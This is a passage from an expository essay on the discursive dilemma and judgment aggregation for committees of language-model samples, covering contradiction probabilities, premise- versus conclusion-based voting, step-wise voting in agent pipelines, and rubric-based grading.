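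Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, drop the assumption that all members have the same probabilities. They let an adversary choose each member's probabilities from a given set and require only the remaining random variation to be independent. Under mild conditions, the highest likelihood of a contradiction the adversary can achieve either is zero, shrinks exponentially with group size n, shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, or does not shrink to zero. The result covers any number of premises, any logical connection between premises and conclusion, and rules that require more than a bare majority.

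### When each sample is usually right

The most important case for AI committees is when the samples are better than chance. Suppose P and Q are both true, and each sample judges each premise correctly with probability p, independently. A sample accepts liability only if it accepts both premises, which happens with probability p².

Condorcet's formula M(n, p) then gives the chance of a contradiction. Both premises pass with probability M(n, p)², and liability passes with probability M(n, p²). Whenever a majority accepts liability, the same members also form majorities for P and for Q. The probability that both premises pass and liability fails is therefore

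M(n, p)² − M(n, p²).

For three samples, this simplifies to 6p⁴(1 − p)². The table shows the result for committees of different sizes.

| Accuracy on each premise | 3 samples | 11 samples | 41 samples | 101 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 12% | 40% | 78% | 96% |
| 0.7 | 13% | 38% | 54% | 58% |
| 0.8 | 10% | 14% | 3% | 0.2% |
| 0.9 | 4% | 0.8% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

The threshold is the value of p at which p² equals one half, about 0.707. Adding samples eventually makes a contradiction nearly certain if p is between 0.5 and 0.707, and nearly impossible if p is higher, but this can take many samples. At 0.7, a sample accepts liability with probability 0.49, which is so close to one half that the outcome is still in doubt with 101 samples. At 0.8, well above the threshold, eleven samples are still more likely to produce a contradiction than three.

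The risk is much lower if either premise is false. With p at 0.7 and only one true premise, the probability of a contradiction is about 6 per cent for three samples and below 0.5 per cent for 41. A panel that approves software only if it passes two checks would therefore contradict itself mostly over software that deserves approval. List shows that the pattern reverses when either premise is enough for the conclusion. A panel that flags a program for either of two flaws would contradict itself mostly over programs with neither. In those cases, a majority would find each flaw absent, but a different majority would flag the program.

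Contradictions become more likely as the number of premises grows. If a conclusion requires k premises, all of them true, a sample accepts it with probability pᵏ, so the threshold becomes 0.5^(1/k). That is about 0.79 for three premises, 0.87 for five and 0.97 for twenty. The probability of a contradiction becomes M(n, p)ᵏ − M(n, pᵏ). For eleven samples and five premises, it is 83 per cent if p is 0.8 and 27 per cent if p is 0.9. If a committee writes a report with twenty true findings, and each sample is right about each finding 95 per cent of the time, only 36 per cent of samples will accept all twenty, so the committee would probably endorse every finding but reject the report as a whole.

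### How well the assumptions fit language models

List assumes that members judge independently, which suits repeated sampling better than it suits a court, where judges hear the same arguments and talk to each other. Runs of one model on a fixed prompt are independent draws from the same distribution, as long as no run can read another's output. If the model tends to misread a question, all its runs share that tendency, but the formula represents this as a low value of p for that question. Different models can share mistakes too, as *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports for panels of AI judges.

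The calculation also assumes that a sample's judgments on the two premises are independent, which is harder to defend, because a run that misunderstands the contract may well get both questions wrong. List points out that such dependence sharply reduces the risk, and that contradictions disappear if each member is right about P exactly when right about Q. Even slight dependence can reverse the limit. In one of his examples, the chance of a contradiction tends to 1 as the group grows when each member accepts both premises with probability 0.49, but in another it tends to 0 when that probability is 0.51. With eleven members, though, the two examples give almost the same risk, 36 and 34 per cent. For committees of ordinary size, a designer should therefore calculate the actual probability instead of relying on the limit.

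A model's average accuracy can also give a misleading estimate of the risk of contradiction, because p varies from question to question. Suppose a model is always right on three quarters of premises and right 60 per cent of the time on the rest, the difficult ones. Its average accuracy is 90 per cent, and for 41 samples at that accuracy the table gives a risk below 0.1 per cent. But if each case combines two true premises at random, one case in sixteen has two difficult premises, and 78 per cent of those cases will produce a contradiction, so the overall rate is about 5 per cent. Cases with one difficult premise produce no contradictions, because every sample accepts the easy premise and the vote on the conclusion therefore matches the vote on the difficult one.

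### What Theorem 4 requires

These thresholds show how much Dietrich and List assume in their Theorem 4, which extends Condorcet's theorem and makes contradictions disappear in large groups. Members must be competent on every issue, meaning that, whatever the facts are, each member is more likely than not to avoid underestimating the correct value and more likely than not to avoid overestimating it. For a yes-or-no question, this means being right more than half the time, whichever answer is correct.

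In the contract case, assuming that members are competent on every issue means assuming they are competent on R when P and Q are both true, which requires p² to exceed one half. This assumption therefore rules out exactly the range of accuracies, from 0.5 to 0.707, in which List finds that contradictions become nearly certain. With five premises, it rules out every accuracy up to 0.87.

Dietrich and List also prove a weaker version, Theorem 5, for members who only *tend* to be competent. In some situations, a member's probability of judging correctly can fall below one half, provided that a given shortfall is never more likely than an equal margin above one half. Larger groups are still more accurate on the issue, but their accuracy generally doesn't approach 100 per cent. The argument that contradictions must vanish no longer works, because it relied on the group's judgments approaching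 the truth.

### Three sources of inconsistent answers

The discursive dilemma is only one possible cause of contradictory answers from an AI committee. Designers need to distinguish it from the other causes because they call for different remedies.

A single sample may contradict itself, for example by accepting that there was a valid contract and a breach but denying liability. To detect this, one can ask each run every question on the agenda in a single prompt and have a program check its answers against the rule that connects them. The check needs no voting, so it works even on a single run.

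A conflict can also arise because the designer asked the questions in separate prompts. If 41 runs judge the contract, another 41 judge the breach and another 41 judge liability, the three majorities may contradict each other, but no run has judged the whole agenda. The answers therefore do not form a profile in the sense of judgment aggregation theory, and the designer cannot tell from them whether the runs would have been consistent if asked everything together. Putting the full agenda to a new set of runs would show whether the conflict persists.

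In a true discursive dilemma, every run gives a complete and consistent set of answers, and the contradiction appears only in the vote count. Detecting it requires a record of each run's answers, not just the totals. Suppose 27 of 41 runs accept P, 27 accept Q and 14 accept liability. Every run could be consistent, with 14 accepting both premises, 13 only P, 13 only Q and one neither. The totals would be the same if 27 runs accepted both premises but 13 of those were inconsistent because they denied liability. A designer can remove the inconsistent runs and count again. If the contradiction remains, it is a dilemma among the consistent runs.

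### Measurements of logical inconsistency

Researchers have mostly measured whether one model's answers to related questions agree. *Entailment Closure Failures in Large Language Models* introduces 3,200 test suites to check whether a model affirms premises in separate queries and then denies a conclusion that follows from them. *Logical Consistency Under Pressure* tests eighteen models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,904 questions in 493 logically connected sets. It reports that models frequently contradict themselves, for instance by accepting each step in a chain of implications but rejecting the conclusion.

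High accuracy does not prevent contradictions. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (Gu and Chen, 2026) reworded 350 questions in logically equivalent ways, such as with a double negation. GPT-5.4-mini scored 98.9 per cent on basic accuracy but only 60.3 per cent on the paper's consistency measure. But *LogiConBench* notes that the best models already exceeded 95 per cent on earlier consistency tests, and it offers a harder test for that reason. The rate of contradiction depends on the test, so none of these figures can serve as a general estimate for AI committees.

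*Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning* is closer to what a committee needs because it scores whole sets of answers. On 390 problems with several related questions each, using a logic solver to find and repair conflicts raised set consistency from 0.56 to 0.94.

Differences between prompts can also produce contradictions. In *Configuration Perturbation Induces Logical Contradictions Across Related Queries*, Subramaniam gave four models 120 pairs of related questions while varying the system prompt and the request for step-by-step reasoning. Contradictions were roughly twice as common when the two questions in a pair had different settings. A designer who writes a separate prompt for each premise therefore adds a source of conflict unrelated to voting.

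### Measurements of voting over samples

Researchers usually test voting one question at a time, by checking whether the most common answer is correct. The method's name, self-consistency, is misleading here because the method doesn't check for logical consistency. These studies still show when samples are reliable enough for the thresholds to matter.

Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Consistency for Accurate and Coherent LLM Answer Aggregation*, tested four open models with six or twelve responses per question. On questions where the responses disagreed, the vote was on average 4.4 to 5.6 percentage points more accurate than a single response. It was still right only 45 to 53 per cent of the time, well below the accuracy needed for a conclusion that depends on two or more premises.

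Voting can also lower accuracy, as Condorcet's theorem predicts. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) analyses 40 answers per question from two older models. On a logical deduction task, majority voting raised the accuracy of code-davinci-002 from 81.75 to 87.13 per cent but lowered that of Vicuna-13B from 28.92 to 23.47 per cent. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) finds that a vote over 64 samples reduces small models' accuracy on most hard science problems, and confirms this on 151 problems set aside in advance. If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to select it. Theorem 5 allows such misleading situations, which Theorem 4 excludes.

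Voting can lower scores even with stronger models. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three Gemini runs scored lower than a single call (77.38 against 78.54) because the runs often misread a scene in the same way.

Giving confident samples more weight has had mixed results. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares seven such methods across eight models and five benchmarks, and none improves significantly on a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations. In *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?*, Sakai, Song and Larson (2026) raised accuracy from 40.7 to 42.2 per cent on 12,032 questions by transferring votes from uncertain groups of samples to groups with similar reasoning, but they tested only one small model. Neither study tests whether the winning answers to different questions are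 consistent with each other.

Contradictions between majorities also require samples that disagree. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) found in *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials* that small models typically gave consistent answers to between 50 and 85 per cent of questions when asked repeatedly. Medium-sized models appeared much more stable. When a model's runs nearly always agree, voting over them will seldom produce contradictions.

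### An experiment that would measure the dilemma

A literature search in October 2026 found no experiment that puts a full set of connected questions to an AI committee and counts the inconsistent majorities. The nearest precedent is *Probability of Inconsistencies in Theory Revision* (2014), which models agents that are not language models. These agents update logically connected beliefs by averaging and can end up with an inconsistent theory. Liu and Xia blame the shortage of data on courts and similar bodies deciding rarely and in private. Panels of language models avoid this problem because anyone can run the same panel thousands of times.

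A suitable experiment could use 200 short case files with known answers and an explicit rule, such as "liable if and only if there was a valid contract and a breach". The files should cover all four combinations of true and false premises equally, because the theory predicts that contradictions will occur mostly where both premises are true. They should also vary in difficulty, because a model that is right about each premise 99 per cent of the time will produce almost no contradictions to count.

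For each file, 41 runs would answer all three questions in one prompt, and the researchers would keep each run's answers together. Half the runs should give the verdict first, since a model that has just accepted both premises may simply derive the verdict from them. A program would count and discard the runs that contradict themselves, take the majority answer to each question from the remaining runs, and record whether those majority answers contradict one another. As a control, a separate group of 41 runs would answer each question on its own. The experiment would take 32,800 runs, compared with the roughly 1.5 million that Sakai and colleagues generated.

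The researchers could then compare the observed rate with M(n, p)² − M(n, p²), using the accuracy measured on each file. A much lower rate would suggest that runs tend to get both premises right or both wrong. Drawing smaller committees of three or eleven from the same runs would show whether adding samples makes contradictions more or less common. Repeating the test with three and five premises would show how quickly the risk of contradiction grows with the number of premises.

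## Voting on the premises or on the conclusion

A court can avoid contradicting itself by voting on only some of the questions. Under the *premise-based procedure*, the judges vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results. Under the *conclusion-based procedure*, they vote only on the conclusion, and the court takes no position on the premises.

In the contract case, the defendant is liable under the premise-based procedure but not under the conclusion-based procedure. When a conclusion requires all its premises, the results can differ only in this direction, and only in a discursive dilemma. In *The Discursive Dilemma and Public Reason* (2006), List puts the expected frequency of different results in large groups at one case in eight, if every probability distribution over the four judgment sets is equally conceivable. If a designer records the answers of each run on an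 AI committee to all the questions, they can compute both verdicts and see which cases depend on the choice of procedure.

### The case for each procedure

The main argument for voting on premises is that the group can publish its reasons and stick to them. List points out that people expect individuals to justify what they do and to stay coherent from one issue to the next, and that on some accounts of democracy, groups should do the same. If another customer sues the next year under the same contract, a court that voted on the premises has already found the contract valid and can follow that finding. A court that voted only on liability has no such finding to follow, and the two judges in its majority disagreed about whether the contract was valid.

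Publishing the reasons for a decision also lets people challenge them. Hartmann and Sprenger (2011), in *Judgment aggregation and the problem of tracking the truth*, describe a job applicant who is unsuitable for the job but can contest her rejection because it rests on mistaken grounds. That is a disadvantage for the employer, but it also exposes mistakes. A borrower who learns that a panel of models rejected a loan because of low income can produce a payslip, but has little to respond to if told only that most of the models voted to reject the loan.

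The argument for voting on the conclusion is that a group should do what most of its members think it should do. In one of List's examples, legislators all want to protect a natural habitat, but some have scientific reasons, some religious and some economic. If only a third of the legislators support each reason, a premise-based vote rejects all three and leaves the habitat unprotected. The legislators don't need to agree on a reason, and trying to agree on one could do harm. An atheist who would vote for protection might object to a declaration that the habitat is God's creation.

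This last point matters little for AI committees, because models have no religious convictions that a declaration could offend. But agreement on a conclusion can be evidence for it. If every model on a panel labels a program unsafe, it would be strange to release the program because no single flaw got a majority of the votes. Whether that evidence should outweigh the votes on the premises depends on which procedure is right more often.

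### Which procedure is more often right

Bovens and Rabinowicz (2006), in *Democratic answers to complex questions*, used Condorcet's jury theorem to compare the accuracy of the two procedures. A shorter version, *Democracy and Argument* (2004), uses the example of a university department that should grant tenure only to candidates who are good at both teaching and research. Each member judges each premise correctly with the same probability p, and all these judgments are independent.

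For three judges with p at 0.7, a majority is right about any one premise with probability 0.784. The formulas give these probabilities of a correct verdict in the contract case:

| Premises that are true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.615 | 0.485 |
| One | 0.831 | 0.886 |
| Neither | 0.953 | 0.977 |

If both premises are true, the premise-based procedure yields liability only if a majority accepts each one, which has probability 0.784² = 0.615. A single judge accepts liability with probability 0.49, so a majority of the three accepts it with probability 0.485.

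Suppose there was a valid contract but no breach. The premise-based verdict is wrong only if a majority correctly finds a contract and a majority wrongly finds a breach, which has probability 0.784 × 0.216 = 0.169. A single judge makes the same mistake with probability 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and so votes correctly on liability with probability 0.79. A majority of three judges is then right with probability 0.886. If both premises are false, each judge votes correctly on liability with probability 0.91, and the majority is right with probability 0.977.

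The conclusion-based procedure does better when the conclusion is false because judges can then correctly reject liability even if they are wrong about the premises. In the case with a valid contract and no breach, a judge who gets both premises wrong believes that there was a breach but no valid contract. That judge still votes against liability, which helps the court reach the right verdict if it votes on the conclusion. If the court votes on the premises, the same judge wrongly votes that there was a breach. When the conclusion is true, a judge can reach it only by getting both premises right.

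The advantage of each procedure therefore depends on how likely the premises were to begin with. The procedures give different verdicts only in a dilemma, so comparing them requires the probability of liability given that a dilemma has appeared. With three equally reliable judges, two votes for a premise and one against are equivalent to a single vote for it. If each judge is right with probability 0.7 and each premise was as likely true as false beforehand, each premise now has probability 0.7. Both are then true with probability 0.49, so a verdict of no liability is very slightly more likely to be correct.

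Over all cases, when each premise is equally likely to be true or false, the conclusion-based procedure is right 80.9 per cent of the time and the premise-based procedure 80.7 per cent. The premise-based procedure becomes more accurate than the conclusion-based one when the prior probability of each premise exceeds about 0.51. At a prior of 0.7, the premise-based procedure is right 73.6 per cent of the time and the conclusion-based procedure 69.8 per cent. At 0.3, the figures are 87.1 and 89.5 per cent.

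Voting on the premises is more accurate over a wider range of priors when the group is larger or more competent. With eleven judges instead of three, the break-even prior falls from 0.51 to about 0.26. If there are still three judges but each is right about each premise 90 per cent of the time, it falls to about 0.21. Bovens and Rabinowicz find that the premise-based procedure is more accurate for most combinations of group size, competence and prior. The conclusion-based procedure is more accurate mainly when small groups of less competent members judge claims that are unlikely to be true.

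List argues against summing up a procedure's accuracy in one overall figure. A medical test that always comes back negative is useless, but if the disease is rare enough it is nearly always right. He prefers to state separately how often a procedure is right when the conclusion is true and when it is false. The conclusion-based procedure can resemble that test. If members are better than chance on each premise but below the 0.707 threshold, a large department that votes on the conclusion will deny tenure to almost every candidate, however good. The objection has less force for three judges, who still find liability in 48.5 per cent of the cases where it exists.

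Separate figures also matter because the two kinds of error seldom cost the same. Suppose three judges with p at 0.7 decide 10,000 cases, and each premise is true half the time. These are the expected numbers of mistakes:

| | Wrongly found liable | Wrongly found not liable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 963 | 963 | 1,926 |
| Conclusion-based | 626 | 1,287 | 1,913 |

The totals are almost equal, so the choice depends on which mistake is worse. Consider three models that approve software only when it passes two security checks. If approving unsafe software is twice as bad as rejecting safe software, they should approve only when the probability that it is safe exceeds two thirds. In a dilemma, that would require a prior probability of about 0.66 or more of passing each check. Below that, the designer should use the conclusion-based procedure. List notes that in tenure decisions,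 a university worried about its reputation has reason to prefer a vote on the conclusion, while the candidate has reason to prefer a vote on the premises.

All of this reverses when one premise is enough for the conclusion. A panel that flags a program for either of two flaws will raise fewer alarms if it votes on each flaw separately. If missing a flaw is the worse mistake, voting on the conclusion is again safer.

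### Right for the right reasons

A group can reach a correct verdict while being wrong about the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz therefore also calculate how often each procedure gets the verdict right for the right reasons. For the premise-based procedure, this means that the majority vote on every premise is correct. For the conclusion-based procedure, it means that more than half the members are each right about every premise.

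In the case with a valid contract but no breach, the premise-based procedure reaches the correct verdict with probability 0.831. This figure has three parts:

- The majorities are right about both the contract and the breach (0.615).
- They are right that there was no breach but wrongly reject the contract (0.169).
- They are wrong about both (0.047).

If we count only correct conclusions reached for the right reasons, the premise-based figure falls to 0.615. The conclusion-based figure falls further, from 0.886 to 0.485, so the premise-based procedure now does better. These results hold whichever premises are true.

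The premise-based procedure can never do worse by this standard. If more than half the members are right about both premises, the majority on each premise must also be right. But the majority on each premise can be right even when no more than half the members are right about both, because the members who are right about the contract may not all be the same ones who are right about the breach.

Hartmann and Sprenger consider this comparison unfair to the alternative. The three judges may hold three different views of the case, leaving none with an absolute majority, and Bovens and Rabinowicz count every such outcome as a failure. Hartmann and Sprenger instead let the group adopt the complete judgment set with the most supporters, and they break ties in favor of the member who comes first on a numbered list. For the three judges, this raises the probability of getting everything right from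 0.485 to 0.565, which is still below 0.615.

They then prove a more general result about *unbiased* procedures, which treat every premise and its negation alike. Under such a procedure, if all members reverse their answers on a premise, the group's answer on it reverses too. If members are right about each premise more than half the time, no unbiased procedure is more likely than the premise-based one to get the whole judgment set right. This holds for any odd number of members and any prior probabilities.

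The proof first assumes that all possible judgment sets are equally likely in advance. The members' votes are then the only evidence, and the best-supported judgment set is the one that follows the majority on each premise. The proof then shows that an unbiased procedure is equally reliable whichever judgment set is true, so changing the prior probabilities cannot change the ranking.

The theorem does not contradict the earlier result that the conclusion-based procedure sometimes has the better verdicts. With even prior odds, the dilemma among the three judges leaves these probabilities:

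| State of affairs | Probability | Liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Valid contract and breach | 0.49 | yes |
| Valid contract, no breach | 0.21 | no |
| Breach, no valid contract | 0.21 | no |
| Neither | 0.09 | no |

The premise-based procedure selects the most probable account of the case, that there was a valid contract and a breach. But the three accounts without liability have a combined probability of 0.51, so the conclusion-based verdict is more likely to be correct.

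Whether a group needs the right reasons for its decision depends on what people will do with those reasons. Hartmann and Sprenger describe a city council that refuses to build a harbour because it expects the harbour to be unprofitable. The council later learns that the harbour would have made money but badly damaged a marine reserve. Refusing was still correct, so the mistake about profits did no harm. By contrast, if a panel of models rejects a faulty program but identifies the wrong flaw, a programmer may spend a week repairing code that worked.

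### When the conclusion is easier to judge

These calculations all assume that members can judge the premises better than chance. List describes a space agency's board that must decide whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. The experts may be good at sensing that something is wrong but have trouble identifying which component is at fault.

Suppose a board of eleven experts must judge whether a shuttle is safe when one of its five components is faulty. Each expert independently has a 0.7 chance of suspecting a fault and blaming a single component: a 0.3 chance of blaming the faulty one and a 0.1 chance of blaming each of the other four. If the board votes on whether the shuttle is safe, it detects the danger 92 per cent of the time. If it votes on each component, a majority blames some component only about 8 per cent of the time, and otherwise the board declares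 the shuttle safe. Adding experts makes the vote on safety more accurate and the vote on components less accurate.

This doesn't conflict with Hartmann and Sprenger's theorem, which requires members to be right about every premise more than half the time, whereas each expert here has only a 0.3 chance of recognising the faulty component as faulty. List concludes that a group should vote on the propositions its members can judge better than chance, whether those are the premises or the conclusion. The designer of an AI committee can identify these propositions by running the models on cases with known answers and measuring their accuracy on each proposition, separately for cases where it is true and cases where it is false.

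Models on a mixed panel may also differ in accuracy, but Bovens and Rabinowicz assume all members are equally reliable. *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments* reports that the economists de Clippel and Eliaz allowed for such differences and still found the premise-based procedure superior most of the time.

Some readers took List and Pettit's book *Group Agency* (2011) to favour premise-based voting in general. In 2012, List and Pettit said that they had never meant premise-based voting to be the default. Examples like the shuttle show why it would be a poor default.

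### Disputes about the premises

Even when members judge the premises well, it may be unclear which propositions are the premises. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that the premise-based verdict can change with the level of detail at which a group votes. Suppose a contract is valid if there was either a signed document or a spoken agreement, and there was a breach if the goods were either late or faulty. The group could vote on validity and breach, or on each of the four more detailed propositions.

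| | Signed | Spoken | Late | Faulty | Valid contract | Breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | no | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 3 | no | no | no | no | no | no |
| Majority | no | no | no | no | yes | yes |

If the court votes on the four detailed questions, it rejects all of them and must find the defendant not liable. If it votes on the contract and the breach, it finds the defendant liable, as it would by voting directly on liability. The conclusion-based procedure avoids this instability because it doesn't use votes on the premises.

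A defender of premise-based voting can reply that existing rules often determine how specific the premises should be, because a statute, marking rubric or lending policy lists the criteria to vote on. Where no such list exists, the designer has to choose the criteria, and should do so before seeing any votes. If models can reliably tell that the goods were defective but often disagree about the defect, then for accuracy the better premise is the broader question of whether the goods were defective at all.

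Premises can also be logically connected. Suppose a panel ranks three drafts and uses the pairwise comparisons as its premises. The majorities may form a cycle, in which case no ranking follows from them. Hartmann and Sprenger assume that every combination of answers to the premises is possible, and the premise-based procedure guarantees a consistent result only under that assumption. For premises that are not independent in this way, they refer to *The premiss-based approach to judgment aggregation* (Mongin and Dietrich, 2010).

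Links in the evidence cause less trouble. If judges tend to get both premises right or both wrong, dilemmas are rarer, so the two procedures agree more often. The premises may also tend to be true together, for example because customers with valid contracts are more likely to sue over real breaches. That changes how often each row of the accuracy table applies, but not the probabilities in it.

Members may also reach the conclusion for reasons that are not on the agenda. Bovens and Rabinowicz mention academics who ignore a candidate's teaching or apply private criteria. Such reasons stay hidden in a vote on tenure, but they are harder to act on when members vote on teaching and research separately, because a member with a private objection would have to misreport their view of one of the premises. Members who care mostly about the verdict might still do so. Bovens and Rabinowicz leave open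 how much accuracy the premise-based procedure gains by making such reasons harder to act on.

Excluding such reasons helps only if they are irrelevant. If a lending policy forbids considering an applicant's postcode, a vote on the permitted criteria makes it harder for a model to reject someone because of it. But a model reviewing software may find that a program passes both listed checks and still notice a serious flaw that nobody thought to list. The designer can allow for this by adding a premise such as "the program has no other serious flaw". Models that noticed different flaws can then all vote against that premise, and the panel can reject the program without agreeing on what is wrong with it.

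## Splitting a task among agents as premise-based voting

In a pipeline for the contract case, code derives the verdict from separate findings on the contract and the breach. A designer can have a panel of runs vote on each finding instead of leaving it to a single agent. In *Group knowledge and group rationality* (2005), List calls this a *distributed premise-based procedure*. Each member specialises in one premise and votes only on that one, and the group derives the conclusion from the results.

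The ordinary premise-based procedure gives up systematicity. The distributed version also gives up anonymity, because a specialist's opinion counts on only one question. When six human experts split into two panels of three, each premise gets three votes instead of six. A designer who pays for each answer a model gives loses no votes by splitting the task, since six answers provide three votes on each of two premises however the designer divides them among the agents. If specialised prompts or models are even slightly more accurate on their own question, the split is an improvement.

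Many pipelines go further and assign a single agent to each part. *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?* (2026) describes a shopping task in which a searcher browses products and summarises the candidates for a verifier, which picks the purchase from that summary. In a simulated household, an explorer finds the objects and reports where they are, and an executor then moves them without searching again. These agents divide the labour without voting. In the terms of the impossibility theorems, each is a dictator over its own question, so no other agent outvotes the explorer if it reports the wrong countertop.

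### Conclusions that every agent would reject

Suppose one agent judges whether a contract was valid and another judges whether it was breached. The first finds the contract valid, but would have denied the breach if asked. The second finds a breach, but would have called the contract invalid. The code returns "liable", although both agents would have rejected that verdict.

When a whole committee votes on two premises, it can't reach a conclusion that every member opposes, because any two majorities share at least one member, who accepts both premises. The employees in List and Pettit's example needed three premises to reach such a conclusion, but specialists who each judge one premise need only two. If each of two specialists would judge each premise correctly with probability p, independently, the probability of such a verdict is p²(1 − p)², whichever premises are true. That is 4.4 per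 cent when p is 0.7 and 0.8 per cent when p is 0.9.

Such a verdict may still be correct. If the two agents are equally reliable on both questions, their opinions cancel out, and liability is no more likely than it was before they answered. But suppose each agent is right 90 per cent of the time on its own question and 60 per cent on the other's, and each premise was as likely true as false beforehand. Then each premise has a probability of 0.86 given both opinions, and liability has a probability of 0.73. The pipeline is therefore more likely to be right than its two agents, who would both have rejected liability. A designer can find out which situation applies by testing every agent on every sub-question, including those assigned to other agents.

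### How errors multiply

If an agent gets each of a task's k steps right with probability q, independently of the other steps, the chance that it gets every step right is qᵏ. If n agents vote on each step, the chance rises to M(n, q)ᵏ, where M is Condorcet's formula.

| Accuracy per step | Steps | No vote | Three votes per step | Eleven votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 35% | 75% | 99.7% |
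| 0.9 | 100 | under 0.01% | 6% | 97% |
| 0.99 | 10 | 90% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | 97% | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | under 0.01% | 74% | over 99.9% |

These figures give the chance that every step is right, which is a stricter standard than a correct final answer. In the contract case, a wrong finding on the contract doesn't change the verdict if there was no breach. A wrong step is more likely to spoil the final answer in pipelines whose steps feed into each other. *OrchestraBench* (2026) planted faults in pipelines of Claude agents and measured how far each one spread. For errors of meaning, which look like ordinary output, the average spread rose from 0.93 to 4.67 as the pipelines grew from three stages to seven. Tool failures did not spread, presumably because the next agent could see that something had gone wrong.

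Voting does not fix a step that the agents usually get wrong. One such step is enough to ruin a long chain, and extra votes on it make failure more likely. The vote count may not show which step is at fault. For the small models in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, agreement among the samples did not predict whether they were right.

### A vote at each of a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most extreme test of step-wise voting so far. Its system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes at least 1,048,575 moves. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In earlier tests, single models solved the puzzle reliably only with up to five or six disks.

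Each agent in MAKER makes one move. It receives the general strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and it returns the next move and the position that results. The system samples answers until one of them is a fixed number of votes ahead of every other. If d is that margin and the right answer has only one rival, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − q)/q)ᵈ).

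When q is 0.999 and the margin is three, a step fails about once in a billion times, so the whole puzzle is solved correctly 99.9 per cent of the time. When q is 0.99, the same margin gives only 34 per cent, but a margin of four gives 99 per cent. The necessary margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so the method scales well.

Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model, with a margin of three, and the system made no errors. It also discarded replies that were too long or badly formatted, on the theory that both tend to accompany faulty reasoning. Discarding them mattered because mistakes in individual replies were not quite independent. A few steps were much harder than the rest for no apparent reason, and one took 18 rounds of voting. Removing the suspect replies reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong.

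They did not run the alternative of sampling whole solutions and voting on those, but they compared the two methods by formula. Under their assumptions, the odds of the right solution against its closest rival are the same however long the solution is. But voting on long solutions takes many samples, because a vote needs matching answers and long answers seldom match. With 1,000 steps and 99 per cent accuracy on each, a fully correct run turns up about once in 23,000 samples. This argument is strong when the answer is the whole sequence of steps, but much weaker for a yes-or-no verdict, because runs can easily agree on a verdict after taking different steps.

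The puzzle also suits the method unusually well because the researchers supplied the strategy, every step has one right answer, and the solution consists of the moves themselves.

### Grading by rubric

Researchers who use language models as graders must choose whether to have them judge the premises or only the conclusion. *Prosa* (2026) defines rubric scoring as giving a yes or no on each criterion and taking the percentage of yeses as the score. In holistic scoring, the grader may read the same criteria but returns only one overall mark. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), graders judge one criterion at a time to avoid the halo effect, in which a good impression on one point raises the marks on others.

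A percentage differs from the court's doctrine because strength on one criterion can make up for failure on another. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) kept the criteria and their verdicts fixed and changed only the weighting and grouping. This made little difference, and one weighting scheme gained 0.27 percentage points. The result doesn't cover a rule that fails an answer for missing any one criterion, which could still give quite different grades.

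The choice of criteria for the grader to judge matters far more. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked models whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly or not at all. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions with several correct answers, the partly supported answers left out half of what the reference contained. GPT-4.1 was right 72 per cent of the time with a holistic rubric. Its accuracy fell to 56.5 per cent when it split the answer into claims and checked each one, but rose to 93 per cent when it split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered them.

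The reason is that an answer can leave out much of what it should cover even if every claim in it is true, so those premises don't settle whether it is complete. On questions about common misconceptions, where the bad answers contradicted the reference, checking the answer's claims did at least as well as the holistic rubric. Zhang built the labels to reward completeness, and on 60 cases that he graded himself by a looser standard, checking the claims did better than the rubric.

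One call to one model produced each grade on both sides of this comparison, so there was no vote. The comparison was also not strictly premise-based, because the requested reply listed the verdict before the claims and no program derived one from the other. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a choice closer to the committee designer's. The company's engineers tried separate judges for accuracy, citations, completeness and other criteria. They reported, without publishing figures, that a single call covering the whole rubric was more consistent and closer to human graders.

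### Legal questions and requests from superiors

Law is the natural place to look for step-wise voting because statutes list the conditions under which they apply. In *Investigating Multi-Agent Deliberation in Law*, Steging, van Leeuwen and Zbiegień (2026) gave GPT-5-mini 1,250 yes-or-no questions, 1,000 of them legal, and compared a single call with three committees. In the first, three agents answered, revised their answers twice after reading each other's, and took a majority vote. In the second, a plaintiff and a defendant argued before a judge. In the third, an agent defended its answer against four critics with different styles of objection, all played by one model.

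The average scores of the four arrangements were within 1.5 points of each other. The committees disagreed with the single call on roughly 7.5 to 10 per cent of questions and were right in 43 to 52 per cent of those disagreements, so they lost about as many cases as they gained. The agents always voted or ruled on the whole answer. Steging and colleagues did not test a vote on each legal condition, although one of their datasets, on whether a section of US tax law applies to a set of facts, would suit such a test.

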